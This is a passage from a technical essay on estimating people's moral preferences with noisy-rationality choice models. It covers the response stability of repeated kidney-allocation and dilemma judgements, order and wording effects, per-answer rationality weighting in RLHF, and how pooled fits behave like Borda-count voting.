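A harder pair set someone who would gain 10 years, could work 20 hours, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years against someone who would gain 20 years, could work 40 hours, had no dependants and had waited three years. The first patient was underweight and the second obese. The first patient received 52.9% of the choices, and average stability was 86.4%. (In the first study, two of the three pairs in the right-hand column failed to divide people. About 92% of the answers favoured the same patient,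 and only the pair with 89.7% stability was truly controversial.)

The near-even split on the harder pair came mostly from people disagreeing with one another, since most participants kept to a usual answer. A pair can therefore be controversial in a population without being a close call for many of its members. For each controversial pair in the second study, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer, while three or four scored below 60%. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

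### What a coin-tosser would score

Someone who answers at random will usually score above the 50% minimum for response stability. In ten tosses, a fair coin gives exactly five heads and five tails only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise one side comes up more often, and the measure treats that side as the person's usual answer. For an even number of repeats n, a coin-tosser's average score is

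$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2},$$

which comes to 66% for six repeats, 62% for ten and 59% for twenty. The floor was therefore about 62% in the first kidney study. In the second it lay between 59% and 62%, depending on how many sessions a participant had completed. The few people who scored below 60% on a controversial pair did no better than a coin.

Even after ten repeats, the score is barely higher for a person with a weak preference than for a person with none. The person in the running example, who at β = 1 picks Patient A 62% of the time, would score 66% on average, only four percentage points more than someone choosing at random. The score is also imprecise at the top of the scale. Someone who picks the same patient 90% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of a perfect record over ten repeats, so a perfect score does not prove that a person never errs.

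An average of 86 to 88% is still far above the floor. A person who chose one patient 86% of the time would have log-odds of about 1.8 for that choice, more than three times the 0.5 that separates Patients A and B at β = 1.

### More reversals on close calls

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will contradict themselves more often when the two utilities are close, and the participants did. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and calculated the utility difference for each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs of the second study, stability rose with this difference, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.54. On the uncontroversial pairs, nearly everyone was perfectly stable, so there was little variation to explain.

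Carelessness explains the reversals less well. Average stability in the second study was 93.1% when the researchers counted all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% when they counted only those that took at least nine seconds. When asked to confirm their choices, participants in that study went back to change them in under 2% of trials, so misclicks can't have been common unless people failed to notice them. The number of facts to compare also doesn't seem to matter much. The patients differed on all five features in all three controversial pairs, but they also did in one of the uncontroversial pairs, where stability was 99.0%.

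Participants took longer when they answered against their usual choice. On the hard pair described above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The differences on the other two controversial pairs were smaller but in the same direction. This fits the assumption behind the response-time methods in the previous section.

The correlation of 0.54 is partly circular, however, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, which made up 12 of the 60 questions in each session. If someone keeps switching on a pair, the fitting procedure moves the two utilities closer together, so the switching helps create the small difference that is supposed to explain it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this by estimating the weights only from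 questions that did not repeat.

Their survey was also much larger. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients who could differ on eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of these six, one feature favoured one patient and the rest favoured the other. Two more had two features on each side, and the last two had four on each side. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often on the two lopsided pairs. With six to ten repeats per pair, someone answering at random would depart from their usual answer 34 to 38% of the time, so the highest observed rate is more than half the rate expected from random answering. Stability again rose with the fitted difference in utility, this time without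 the overlap.

A positive relationship between stability and utility difference is a weak test of the Bradley–Terry model, because any link function that rises with the difference would produce one. The model's logistic curve also predicts an exact repeat rate for each difference, including 50% when the difference is zero. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, a regression line through all six pairs puts stability at 86% when the fitted difference is zero. Much of this discrepancy could come from errors in the estimated weights and from fitting a straight line to a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. But some people whose fitted utilities are close may also have a firm reason for their choice that a weighted sum misses. Conflict between strong reasons on both sides could also make people waver on these pairs. Plotting observed repeat rates against predicted ones would help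 to explain the discrepancy, but neither paper includes such a plot.

### Dilemmas, questionnaires and ordinary choices

Other kinds of moral judgement show similar instability to judgements about kidney patients, which might be unusually hard to make. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make people less likely to recognise the stories.

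Among the 288 people who completed both rounds, 49% of ratings changed. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not", ranging from 8% for a dilemma about killing a patient for his organs to 20% for one about gas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The ratings that changed sides moved by an average of 3.6 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart, so these were not just small adjustments around the middle. Just over half of the participants changed sides on at least one dilemma, but only about one in twenty did so on three or more.

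The correlation between the two rounds averaged 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this with earlier figures for moral questionnaires, which range from 0.44 for an interview about moral reasoning to 0.82 for agreement with statements about purity. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) tested dilemmas and two questionnaires in the same project and found them similarly stable on three measures. A correlation does not directly show how often people change their answers, because it also depends on how much people differ from one another. Still, these results give no reason to think that judgements about dilemmas are unusually unstable.

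Non-moral choices vary too. Most studies of them ask each question twice and report how often the answers match, which is a stricter measure than response stability. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time will give the same answer twice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The average match rate in the second kidney study was higher than this because some participants were much more stable than others. The published averages and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person matched about 79 to 82% of the time on the controversial pairs.

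For comparison, in *Experience and rationality under risk*, a study of gambling for money, each participant repeated a choice between options that earlier questions had shown to be almost equally attractive to them, and 70.8% of the answers matched. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, people said whether they would prefer to be dead or in the worst health state that a questionnaire could describe, and 82.7% of the answers matched. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports a low match rate of 57.9%, but participants had three options (either of two treatment packages, or neither).

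| Repeated choice | Answers that matched | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, controversial pairs | 79–82% | 50% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas, same side of the scale or midpoint both times | 75% | 39% |
| Being dead or in the worst health state | 83% | 50% |
| Gambles close to indifference | 71% | 50% |
| Depression treatment, two packages or neither | 58% | 33% |

Moral judgements do not stand out in this table, but the questions differ in difficulty. The gambles were designed to be close calls for each participant, whereas the controversial kidney pairs were ones that participants disagreed about, which could still be easy for each person. The kidney pairs should therefore have a higher match rate, as they do, even if people are equally noisy in moral judgements and gambles when the choices are equally close.

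Summary measures can be much more stable than the single choices behind them. In *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, people chose foods in five sessions over 14 days. The share of choices in which a person picked the healthier food had a reliability of about 0.81, meaning that roughly four-fifths of the variation came from lasting differences between people. A person could have had the same share in every session while choosing different foods. Fitted moral weights also summarize many choices, so they might stay stable even when individual answers change.

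### Why models from different sessions disagree

The fitted weights were less stable than that. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, logistic models fitted to two different sessions from the same person agreed on an average of 82.7% of all possible pairs. Agreement ranged from 67.2% for the least stable participant to 90.0% for the most stable.

Even a perfectly consistent person would not reach 100%, because 60 answers are too few to determine the weights exactly. The researchers therefore built a baseline from an artificial respondent who always follows the same rule. In the second study, this respondent gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. If the patients are tied, it goes to the one with more elderly dependants, and any remaining ties are broken by life gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. Models trained on such answers to the questions the real participants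 had seen agreed 89.3% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues take the real participants' shortfall of 6.6 percentage points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

The artificial respondent, however, never makes an error. Real people with constant weights and a constant β would still fall below the baseline because their random errors differ from one session to the next. For example, suppose a learner asks the person in the running example about Patients A and B 15 times per session and predicts whichever answer was more common. The person has a 62% chance of choosing A each time, so A will be the more common answer in 83% of sessions. Two sessions will therefore lead to the same prediction only 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). If the person had the same utilities but made no errors, every session would lead to the same prediction.

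The gap between 82.7% and 89.3% therefore reflects both steady noise and any real change. To separate them, researchers could take each participant's fitted weights, simulate ten sessions of answers with Bradley–Terry noise, and fit new models to the simulated answers. If the real sessions agreed less often than the simulated ones, constant weights with steady noise could not explain the difference.

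In the second study of the same paper, logistic models of two different people agreed 77.7% of the time, only five percentage points less than two models of the same person. Boerstler and colleagues call this small difference surprising, but it would probably be larger if both comparisons used models trained on the same number of answers. They trained the between-person models on all of each participant's sessions and the within-person models on one session each. A model trained on up to ten times as many answers has less sampling error, so two people's models agreed more often than they would have if each had been trained on a single session.

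### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues used their larger sample to look for different patterns of instability. They measured how much session models agreed beyond chance, then divided the participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on both this measure and average response stability.

| | Models agree more across sessions | Models agree less across sessions |
|---|---|---|
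| Answers more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

Because the researchers divided people at the medians, "stable" only means more stable than about half of the sample. Their score for model stability adds up the agreement between successive sessions, so people who came to fewer sessions would tend to score lower unless the researchers corrected for attendance. Most people fell into the same half on both measures, as the noisy-rationality model predicts, because a low β makes repeated answers vary and the fitted weights less certain.

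The 55 people with unstable answers but relatively stable models fit that account well, since someone whose weights stay constant can still switch answers when the two options are nearly equal. For the 49 with stable answers but less stable models, six repeated pairs may have been too few to reveal a change that affected their other answers.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that the groups differ partly because of how many features people use. They measured the complexity of each session model by its entropy, which is low when one feature dominates and high when all eight matter equally. People whose models had higher entropy gave less stable answers, even when the fitted utility difference was the same. The two groups with unstable answers had the highest entropy.

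Noise could also produce this pattern. If a person clicked at random, the fitted weights would reflect only chance and would be spread across all eight features, so the model would look complex even though the person had considered nothing. Participants' own reports don't show which explanation is right, because those with unstable answers and those with more stable answers both said that many features had mattered to them, even though the more stable participants' models relied on few.

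The groups also differed in how well software could predict their choices. For each person, the researchers trained a neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When a language model (GPT-2) was trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group.

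A 16-point difference is serious for anyone who plans to have software decide on a person's behalf, but it is not evidence that the person's values are changing. If someone chooses the patient they value more only 75% of the time, no model can predict more than 75% of their choices, even with their exact weights. A low β also makes those weights harder to estimate from the same number of answers, which adds errors.

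### Looking for trends

A person with fixed utilities and a fixed β would be just as likely to contradict an answer from yesterday as one from last week. A trend over time is therefore better evidence of change than low average consistency. Keswani and colleagues found several trends, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, with a correlation of −0.12, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the ranks. The correlation pools all participants, so it may partly reflect differences between people. For example, those who left longer gaps may have been less attentive throughout. Comparing short and long gaps within each person would avoid this problem.

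The neural-network model's error rates give stronger evidence. The researchers trained the model on one session and tested it on later sessions. For the group that was unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training after training on the first, third or fourth session. The increase after training on the second session was not quite statistically significant. The increase was modest. After training on the first session, the fitted trend implies a rise of about 4 percentage points between the first ten test questions and the end of the fifth session, compared with about 2 points for the most stable group. The least stable group's error rate was already around 25% at the start, so most of its errors were present immediately after training. Steady noise, an unsuitable model and too few answers could all have contributed to those early errors.

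The significance tests probably overstate how certain this trend is, because ordinary regression treats thousands of answers from a few hundred people as independent. A falling β would also make later answers harder to predict, even if the person's weights stayed the same. Participants might, for example, have grown tired of kidney questions.

In the two groups with stable answers, entropy fell from session to session as the most important feature came to dominate. Participants may have been simplifying how they decided, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Alternatively, β may have risen as they became more practised, since less noise leaves less scatter in the fitted weights. Under either explanation, the weights and β cannot both have stayed constant.

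The largest correlation that Keswani and colleagues report is the least informative. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the total shift in feature importance had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of sessions. This total is the sum of the squared changes between successive sessions, so it cannot fall as sessions are added. It will rise for anyone whose fitted weights vary at all, even if their real weights stay the same.

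The third round of the dilemma study offers another way to look for lasting change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants back after another six to eight days, and 241 provided usable answers. Steady noise makes an exact prediction about them. Suppose a person says "yes" to a dilemma with the same probability, p, each time. If the first two answers differ, "yes, no" and "no, yes" are equally likely, so the second answer is "yes" half the time. The chance that the third answer differs from the second is then

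$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12p=\tfrac12,$$

whatever p is. A second reversal would be less common than this if people had changed their minds for good.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people who changed sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of later changing sides that other people had. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist. Steady noise would also produce higher odds, because people who have already reversed tend to be those for whom the dilemma is close, but some of the changes could still have been lasting. Combined with the average reversal rates, the reported odds imply that roughly a third of those who reversed once did so again, compared with about 9% of the others. This estimate is rough and probably low, because the reported odds exclude lasting differences between people and between dilemmas. It suggests that noise explains most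 of the reversals but perhaps not all. Only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking or talking about a dilemma.

Ratings also became slightly more consistent. The correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the last two, and reversals fell from 14% to 12%. Practice or memory may have made people more reliable, but the less consistent participants may also have been more likely to drop out.

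The psychologist Birnbaum developed a more direct test for small sets of repeated choices. He counts the reversals between each pair of repetitions of a set of questions and measures how much the counts vary. If a person's preferences changed halfway through a two-week study, there would be many reversals between an early and a late session but few between two early ones, so the counts would vary widely. He then compares this variation with that in a computer simulation where each answer is independent and the probabilities never change. Preferences may also drift gradually. *MARTER*, by Birnbaum and Wan, describes a model of this that combines slowly changing parameters with random errors in the answers. Neither kidney paper reports a test like Birnbaum's.

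Two of the kidney surveys, the second study by Boerstler and colleagues and the survey by Keswani and colleagues, showed each repeated pair twice per session. Matches within a session could therefore be compared with matches between days, but the published stability scores pool all the answers. The comparison would help distinguish random errors from changes of mind between days. Suppose one person errs independently on each question and picks Patient A 86% of the time. Another makes up their mind afresh each day, settles on A on 86% of days, and never errs within a day. Both would have a response stability of about 86%, and each person's answers from different days would match 76% of the time. Within a session, the first person's two answers would still match only 76% of the time, while the second person's would always match. Memory could also raise the match rate within a session, despite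 the changes in layout.

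## Systematic effects and disagreement counted as noise

Repeated questions show how much a person's answers vary, but not why. A learner who fits a Bradley–Terry model treats any variation that the utilities don't explain as random error, and accounts for it with a lower β (or, if β is fixed at 1, with smaller weights). Slips of the finger have this effect, and so does a habit of favouring whichever patient comes first on the screen. If the learner pools several people's answers, disagreement between them also has this effect.

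Unlike random slips, answering habits and disagreements between people do not cancel out over enough answers. They can change the order of the fitted utilities as well as their size.

### Which patient comes first

Suppose a person's log-odds of choosing patient A over patient B would be 0.4 if the layout had no influence, and coming first adds 0.8 in a patient's favour. When A comes first, the log-odds are 1.2 and the person picks A 77% of the time. When A comes second, they are −0.4 and the person picks A 40% of the time. A survey that always puts A first triples the apparent strength of the preference, and one that always puts A second makes the person appear to prefer B.

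Adjusting β cannot correct this, because β multiplies the utility gap, whereas the order effect adds to it. Lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5, to allow for noisier answers, raises the gap inferred from the 77% to 2.4 in A's favour, which is even further from the truth.

The usual remedy is to put A first in half of the repetitions. The person then picks A 58% of the time overall, so the learner gets the direction right. But 58% implies log-odds of only 0.34, which is below the true value, and the underestimate worsens as the order effect grows. If coming first added 2.0, the average would be 54% and the log-odds 0.17, less than half the true value. The same order effect would reduce true log-odds of 3.0 to 1.8, a smaller proportional loss. Because small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than large ones, the estimated trade-offs between features are also somewhat wrong. If all gaps shrank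 by the same proportion, only the estimated β would be lower and the trade-offs would be unchanged.

A learner who records the layout can avoid the loss by adding an order term, b, to the model:

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ over }B)}{P(B\text{ over }A)}=\beta\,[U(A)-U(B)]\pm b,$$

with a plus sign when A comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. In the example, the average of 1.2 and −0.4 gives the true 0.4, and half their difference gives the order effect of 0.8. The kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues switched the patients at random from left to right, so their data contain what such a term needs. It does assume that the order effect is the same for every question.

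### One question after another

Most research on order effects in moral psychology instead examines how one case influences the judgement of the next. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people several series of dilemmas in different orders. Order affected the answers when a series contained only one kind of dilemma, but it had no major effect in two other series.

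Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size among professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, lists their percentages. In one dilemma about an oxygen supply, which contrasted an act with an omission, 17% of philosophers judged the two morally equal when the act came first, compared with 29% when the omission came first. The figures for non-academics were 21% and 37%.

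The order of the cases also changed which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had seen the side-effect cases first, 62% agreed that this difference matters, compared with 46% of those who had seen the other cases first. A random error on one case would not carry over to a general principle in this way, so the order seems to have changed one of the model's weights.

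In a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario or other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or framing. The effects were also no smaller among participants who reported having expertise on the issue or having held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Recruiting experts or adding a pause to the survey therefore can't remove order effects, although a pause is a weak test of what prolonged reflection would do.

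Balancing is also less effective against the order of questions than against the position of options. Swapping two options cancels the position effect because A loses as much by coming second as it gains by coming first, but the effects of question order need not be symmetric. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, argues that they are asymmetric, with judgements shifting only for actions that people normally accept, and only straight after a case in which they reject the proposed action.

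Demaree-Cotton gives figures for their experiment, in which participants judged a series of trolley cases. In one case, someone could divert the trolley from five people onto a side track with one person on it. 32% said he should not do this when the series began with the most acceptable action, and 68% when it began with the least acceptable. Opinion about pushing a man off a footbridge hardly changed (76% and 80%). These numbers are rough, because only 25 people saw each order. But a survey that showed each order to half its participants and got the same results would report an even split on diverting the trolley, although each half had a clear majority, in opposite directions. If the answers in the first order are undistorted, balancing the orders removes only half of the distortion.

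### Wording

Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the wording. People were more likely to approve of diverting the trolley when the question was worded in terms of saving the five rather than killing the one, although the outcome was the same. Like the order effects, the wording effects were not always large and did not always appear.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment described the same options either positively, such as lives saved, or negatively, such as lives lost. When different people saw the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and many results were suspiciously close to the threshold of statistical significance. Correcting for the missing studies reduced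 the estimate to 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

Multiplying an effect in standard deviations by 1.81 is a standard way to convert it to log-odds. The corrected effect becomes a log-odds difference of 0.40 between the two wordings, and the uncorrected effect becomes 0.91. If a neutral wording would divide people evenly, the smaller effect means that about 55% would choose a given option under one wording and 45% under the other. With the larger effect, the shares would be about 61% and 39%. These are shifts in groups, so we can infer little about any one person from them, but for comparison with the log-odds differences, Patient A leads Patient B by 0.5 in the running example.

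It is uncertain how far this applies to kidney patients. About 85% of the effects that McDonald and colleagues compared came from one problem, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, or variations on it. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. 72% of participants chose the certain programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. The wording may change how people feel about risk, which plays no part in a choice between two patients whose benefits are certain. The original problem had a somewhat larger average effect (0.55) than all the other scenarios together (0.46), but most of those were variations on it, so the comparison is weak evidence about unrelated cases.

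Demaree-Cotton responds to such findings by arguing that most moral judgements stay the same when the frame changes. Across 30 statistically significant effects of order and wording, she found that the share of people who made a given judgement differed between frames by an average of 20 percentage points. She concluded that about 80% of people would have judged the same way under either frame. She also expects the effects to be weaker outside the laboratory, because most of the experiments used strange dilemmas about which people have no firm opinion.

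McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups is not the probability that the frame determined a given person's answer. The subtraction works if the frame pushes everyone in the same direction. When it pushes people in opposite directions, the shifts cancel and the difference understates how many answers depend on the frame. One study in Demaree-Cotton's own table illustrates this. It asked whether someone is obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. When the question was about "you" instead of a man called Jim, agreement fell from 53% to 19% among non-philosophers but rose from 9% to 36% among philosophers. In a sample with equal numbers of both, agreement would have changed by less than four points. (Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a pure framing effect, since people know things about themselves that they don't know about Jim.)

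Whether 80% is good enough also depends on the purpose. Demaree-Cotton asks whether people can be justified in trusting a moral intuition without further argument, and a 20% chance of having been swayed may be tolerable for that. An estimate of weights is more easily distorted, because a shift from 60% to 40% changes the log-odds by 0.81 and reverses the inferred preference. Firm convictions are safer, since a shift of the same size in log-odds would not reverse them.

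A learner cannot correct for wording as it can for position. Suppose one kidney survey says how many years each patient would gain with the transplant, and another how many years each would lose without it. A person's log-odds of choosing A are 1.2 in the first survey and 0.2 in the second. The effects of the two wordings therefore differ by 1.0, but the true log-odds could be 0.7, with the first wording adding 0.5 and the second subtracting 0.5, or equally 0.2, with the first adding 1.0 and the second having no effect. Two observations cannot determine a preference and two separate biases. Position bias leaves only two unknowns because it must change sign when the patients swap places, but no similar constraint relates the effects of the two wordings.

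Averaging over many wordings doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which wordings to include and how to weight them. This choice arises even when the wordings differ by a single word. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had people judge 15 cases as "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and none of these words is obviously the standard from which the others depart.

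People can also disagree about whether two descriptions of the same outcome are morally equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and so learn something different from each version. Someone may also think that killing is morally different from failing to save, so a wording that emphasizes the killing reminds them of a reason they accept. A learner that treats the two wordings as interchangeable assumes that they are morally equivalent. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that this is disputed and say that it has to be settled case by case.

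### Noise that differs between questions

A single β also implies that a person is equally reliable on every question. If this is false, differences in reliability can look like differences in value.

The person with a weight of 0.1 on a life-year and 0.5 on a dependant values one dependant as much as five years. This person might compare life-years at β = 1 but find dependants harder to think about and answer those questions at β = 0.5. When two patients differ only by ten years, the log-odds would be 1.0 and the person would choose the longer gain 73% of the time. When they differ only by one dependant, the log-odds would be 0.25 and the person would choose the patient with the dependant 56% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout would infer a weight of 0.25 on a dependant, which is equivalent to two and a half years instead of five.

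Questions that set the two features against each other can expose this mistake. If one patient would gain five extra years and the other has a dependant, the person chooses each patient half of the time, whatever β is, because β multiplies a utility difference of zero. The learner's weights instead predict a 56% chance of choosing the patient with the extra years. A survey with many balanced trade-offs therefore gives a more accurate estimate of the ratio between weights than one that mostly varies a single feature at a time.

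Ghosal and colleagues studied how reliability differs across types of feedback. Answering a comparison is often easier than giving a demonstration, in which a person steers a robot to show what it should do. The researchers estimated a separate β for each type by assigning people known goals and measuring how well their feedback served those goals. When simulated people were very noisy, using the fitted β produced much better inferences than using the default of 1, and nearly as good as using the true β.

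Fitting β was less useful when the simulated people were biased. It improved inference for people who were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moments, but not for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In many cases, a learner given the exact bias did far better. In a study with seven real users, fitting β helped with demonstrations, where the researchers had made the controls slippery. It made little difference with comparisons because the users answered them almost without error.

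This kind of calibration does not transfer well to moral judgements. A researcher could tell people to count one dependant as five life-years and record how often they apply the rule correctly. This would measure mistakes in applying the rule, but not the inconsistency that arises when people are unsure how much a dependant should count, which is probably the larger part of the noise in a moral survey.

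### A lower β for suspect answers

A proposal from 2026 gives every answer its own β. In Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model serves as the judge and estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the answer a person chose. The learner then sets

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}.$$

β is close to 1 for answers that look sound and close to 0 for answers that look biased. The constant θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. Because D refers to the answer and not to the question, someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps a high β.

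Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions written to provoke biases such as anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first piece of information. They trained a language model on preferences entirely from simulated annotators, which gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On the larger collection, with about 29,000 questions, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% after. Training with a fixed β instead reduced the score to about 2%. On the smaller collection, which left only 21 questions for testing, the score after training was 49%, compared with 9 to 10% with a fixed β.

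A short calculation explains why no fixed β could have worked. Let g be the fitted utility of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, and let the two kinds of answer have rationality parameters β_c and β_b. With three biased answers for every correct one, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_c g}}+3\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_b g}}.$$

When one judge chooses the correct answer and three biased judges choose the wrong one, the log-likelihood's slope at g = 0 is half of β_c − 3β_b. Here g is the utility of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and β_c and β_b are the rationality parameters of the correct and biased judges. The best fit therefore favours the correct answer only if β_c is more than three times β_b. A model with a single fixed β sets β_c equal to β_b, so it favours the biased majority's answer however low β is. A model that lets β vary between judges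 can favour the minority's answer if it gives the minority a high enough β.

The result therefore depends on the judge's accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.84 with the improvement over a fixed β across types of bias. For the 21 types that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the score rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types on which the judge did little better than chance, it rose by at most one point. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias in the larger collection to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its verdicts on them.

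The questions in these collections had correct answers, but the kidney question has none that a researcher can look up. Someone might choose the patient with a child because the word "child" moved them, or because they believe a child's need for a parent is a strong moral reason, and their answer would be the same either way. If the judge classed such answers as emotional and the learner lowered their β, the fitted weights would reflect the judge's standard more than the person's. Horter and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism, and defend their method by saying that they apply it only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. Position on the screen is a better reason to lower β than emotion, since hardly anyone thinks it morally relevant. But a judge cannot tell from a single answer whether position caused it, and an order term corrects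 for position without a judge.

### Firm disagreement that looks like indifference

The learner often has only a few answers from each person and fits one model to everybody's answers together. This can make disagreement between people look like noise. For the hard kidney pair from the previous section, the answers split 52.9% to 47.1%, even though individual stability averaged 86.4%.

A learner would infer log-odds of 0.12 from the pooled answers, which is close to indifference. A person who gives one answer 86.4% of the time has log-odds of 1.85, about sixteen times as large. If everyone had been that consistent, the pooled answers would correspond to 54% of people leaning clearly towards one patient and 46% leaning just as clearly towards the other.

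The pooled model is accurate only about how a randomly drawn participant will answer, and it is misleading about how people would regard a decision. If everyone were nearly indifferent, a hospital could toss a coin between two patients and expect few complaints. If people were firmly split into two camps, almost half would think the decision wrong whichever patient the hospital chose.

Pooling respondents' judgements can hide a feature's importance. Some respondents might give obese patients lower priority, and others might give them higher priority to counter prejudice. If the two groups are the same size and hold their views equally strongly, the pooled weight on obesity will be close to zero, which could be misread as evidence that people consider obesity irrelevant.

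### A pooled fit is an election

When people disagree on more than two options, the pooled utilities rank the options in an order that perhaps nobody intended. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this is the same order a Borda count gives, a voting method in which each voter ranks the options and each option gets one point for every option below it.

The derivation uses the property of the Bradley–Terry fit from the first section, that each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. Suppose that the survey asks about every pair equally often and that each option has a utility of its own, with no formula relating it to features. Let p_ik be the share of all answers that favour option i over option k. With β = 1, the fitted utilities u satisfy

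$$\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_k)}}=\sum_{k\ne i}p_{ik}\quad\text{for every option } i.$$

If the fitted utility of option i is higher than that of option j, the model gives i a better chance than j against every third option, and a better than even chance against j itself. The left-hand sum is therefore larger for i than for j, so the right-hand sum must be too. If people answer without error, the right-hand sum is the average number of Borda points they would give the option. The option with more points therefore always has the higher fitted utility.

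In an invented example, 60 of 100 people rank three patients X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Each person's judgements are consistent. With one point for each pairwise win, X gets 120 points, Y gets 140 and Z gets 40, so the pooled model puts Y first even though 60 people prefer X to Y.

| Choice | People who make it | Prediction of the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
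| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

Sixty per cent of people think X should get the kidney first, but the model predicts that most people will choose Y over X. If the survey had left out Z, the model would have ranked X first.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on learning how people from many cultures would allocate humanitarian aid, cites the Borda result as a reason not to fit a single utility to everyone. Nowak objects that a Borda count can put a dominated option first, or one that harms a minority. The first objection is correct if "dominated" means that a majority prefers another option, as in the example, but not if it means that everybody does, because an option that everybody ranks above another always gets more points. Nowak also describes the fitted utility as equal to a Borda aggregate, but the derivation shows only that the two rank the options in the same order,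 and only for surveys with equal numbers of questions about each pair.

Using a Borda count is defensible in this example, since nobody ranks Y last and 40 people rank X last. The problem is that a learner who pools the answers adopts this voting method without choosing it, and may then present the result as a measurement of what people value.

### The Moral Machine as an electorate

In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues made the voting explicit. They used decisions from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. According to Nowak, the site has collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

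Noothigattu and colleagues first fitted a separate model to each person, using Thurstone's version of the noisy-rationality model with utility as a weighted sum of features. They then averaged everyone's weights. For each new dilemma, their software calculates the utility of each option from the average weights and chooses the option with the highest utility. They proved that a large family of voting rules, including the Borda count, would choose the same option under the averaged model, so the software doesn't need to hold a vote.

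The voting rules give the same result because averaging has already removed the disagreement among voters. In the averaged model, everyone has the same weights and opinions differ only through random noise, so the choice of rule matters little. That choice can matter a great deal in the real population, so the proof does not show that voters with their own weights would elect the same option.

Averaging the weights can also give a different result from pooling the answers. Suppose that 60% of people favour A by 2.0 and 40% favour B by 4.0. At β = 1, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks B 98% of the time. A wins 54% of the pooled answers, but B leads by 0.4 when the utilities are averaged (0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.6 for B). Strong preferences count for more in an average of utilities because a choice frequency cannot exceed 100%. That could be an advantage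 if the 4.0 reflected stronger conviction, but as with any fitted scale, it may only reflect more careful answering.

### Separate weights without separate surveys

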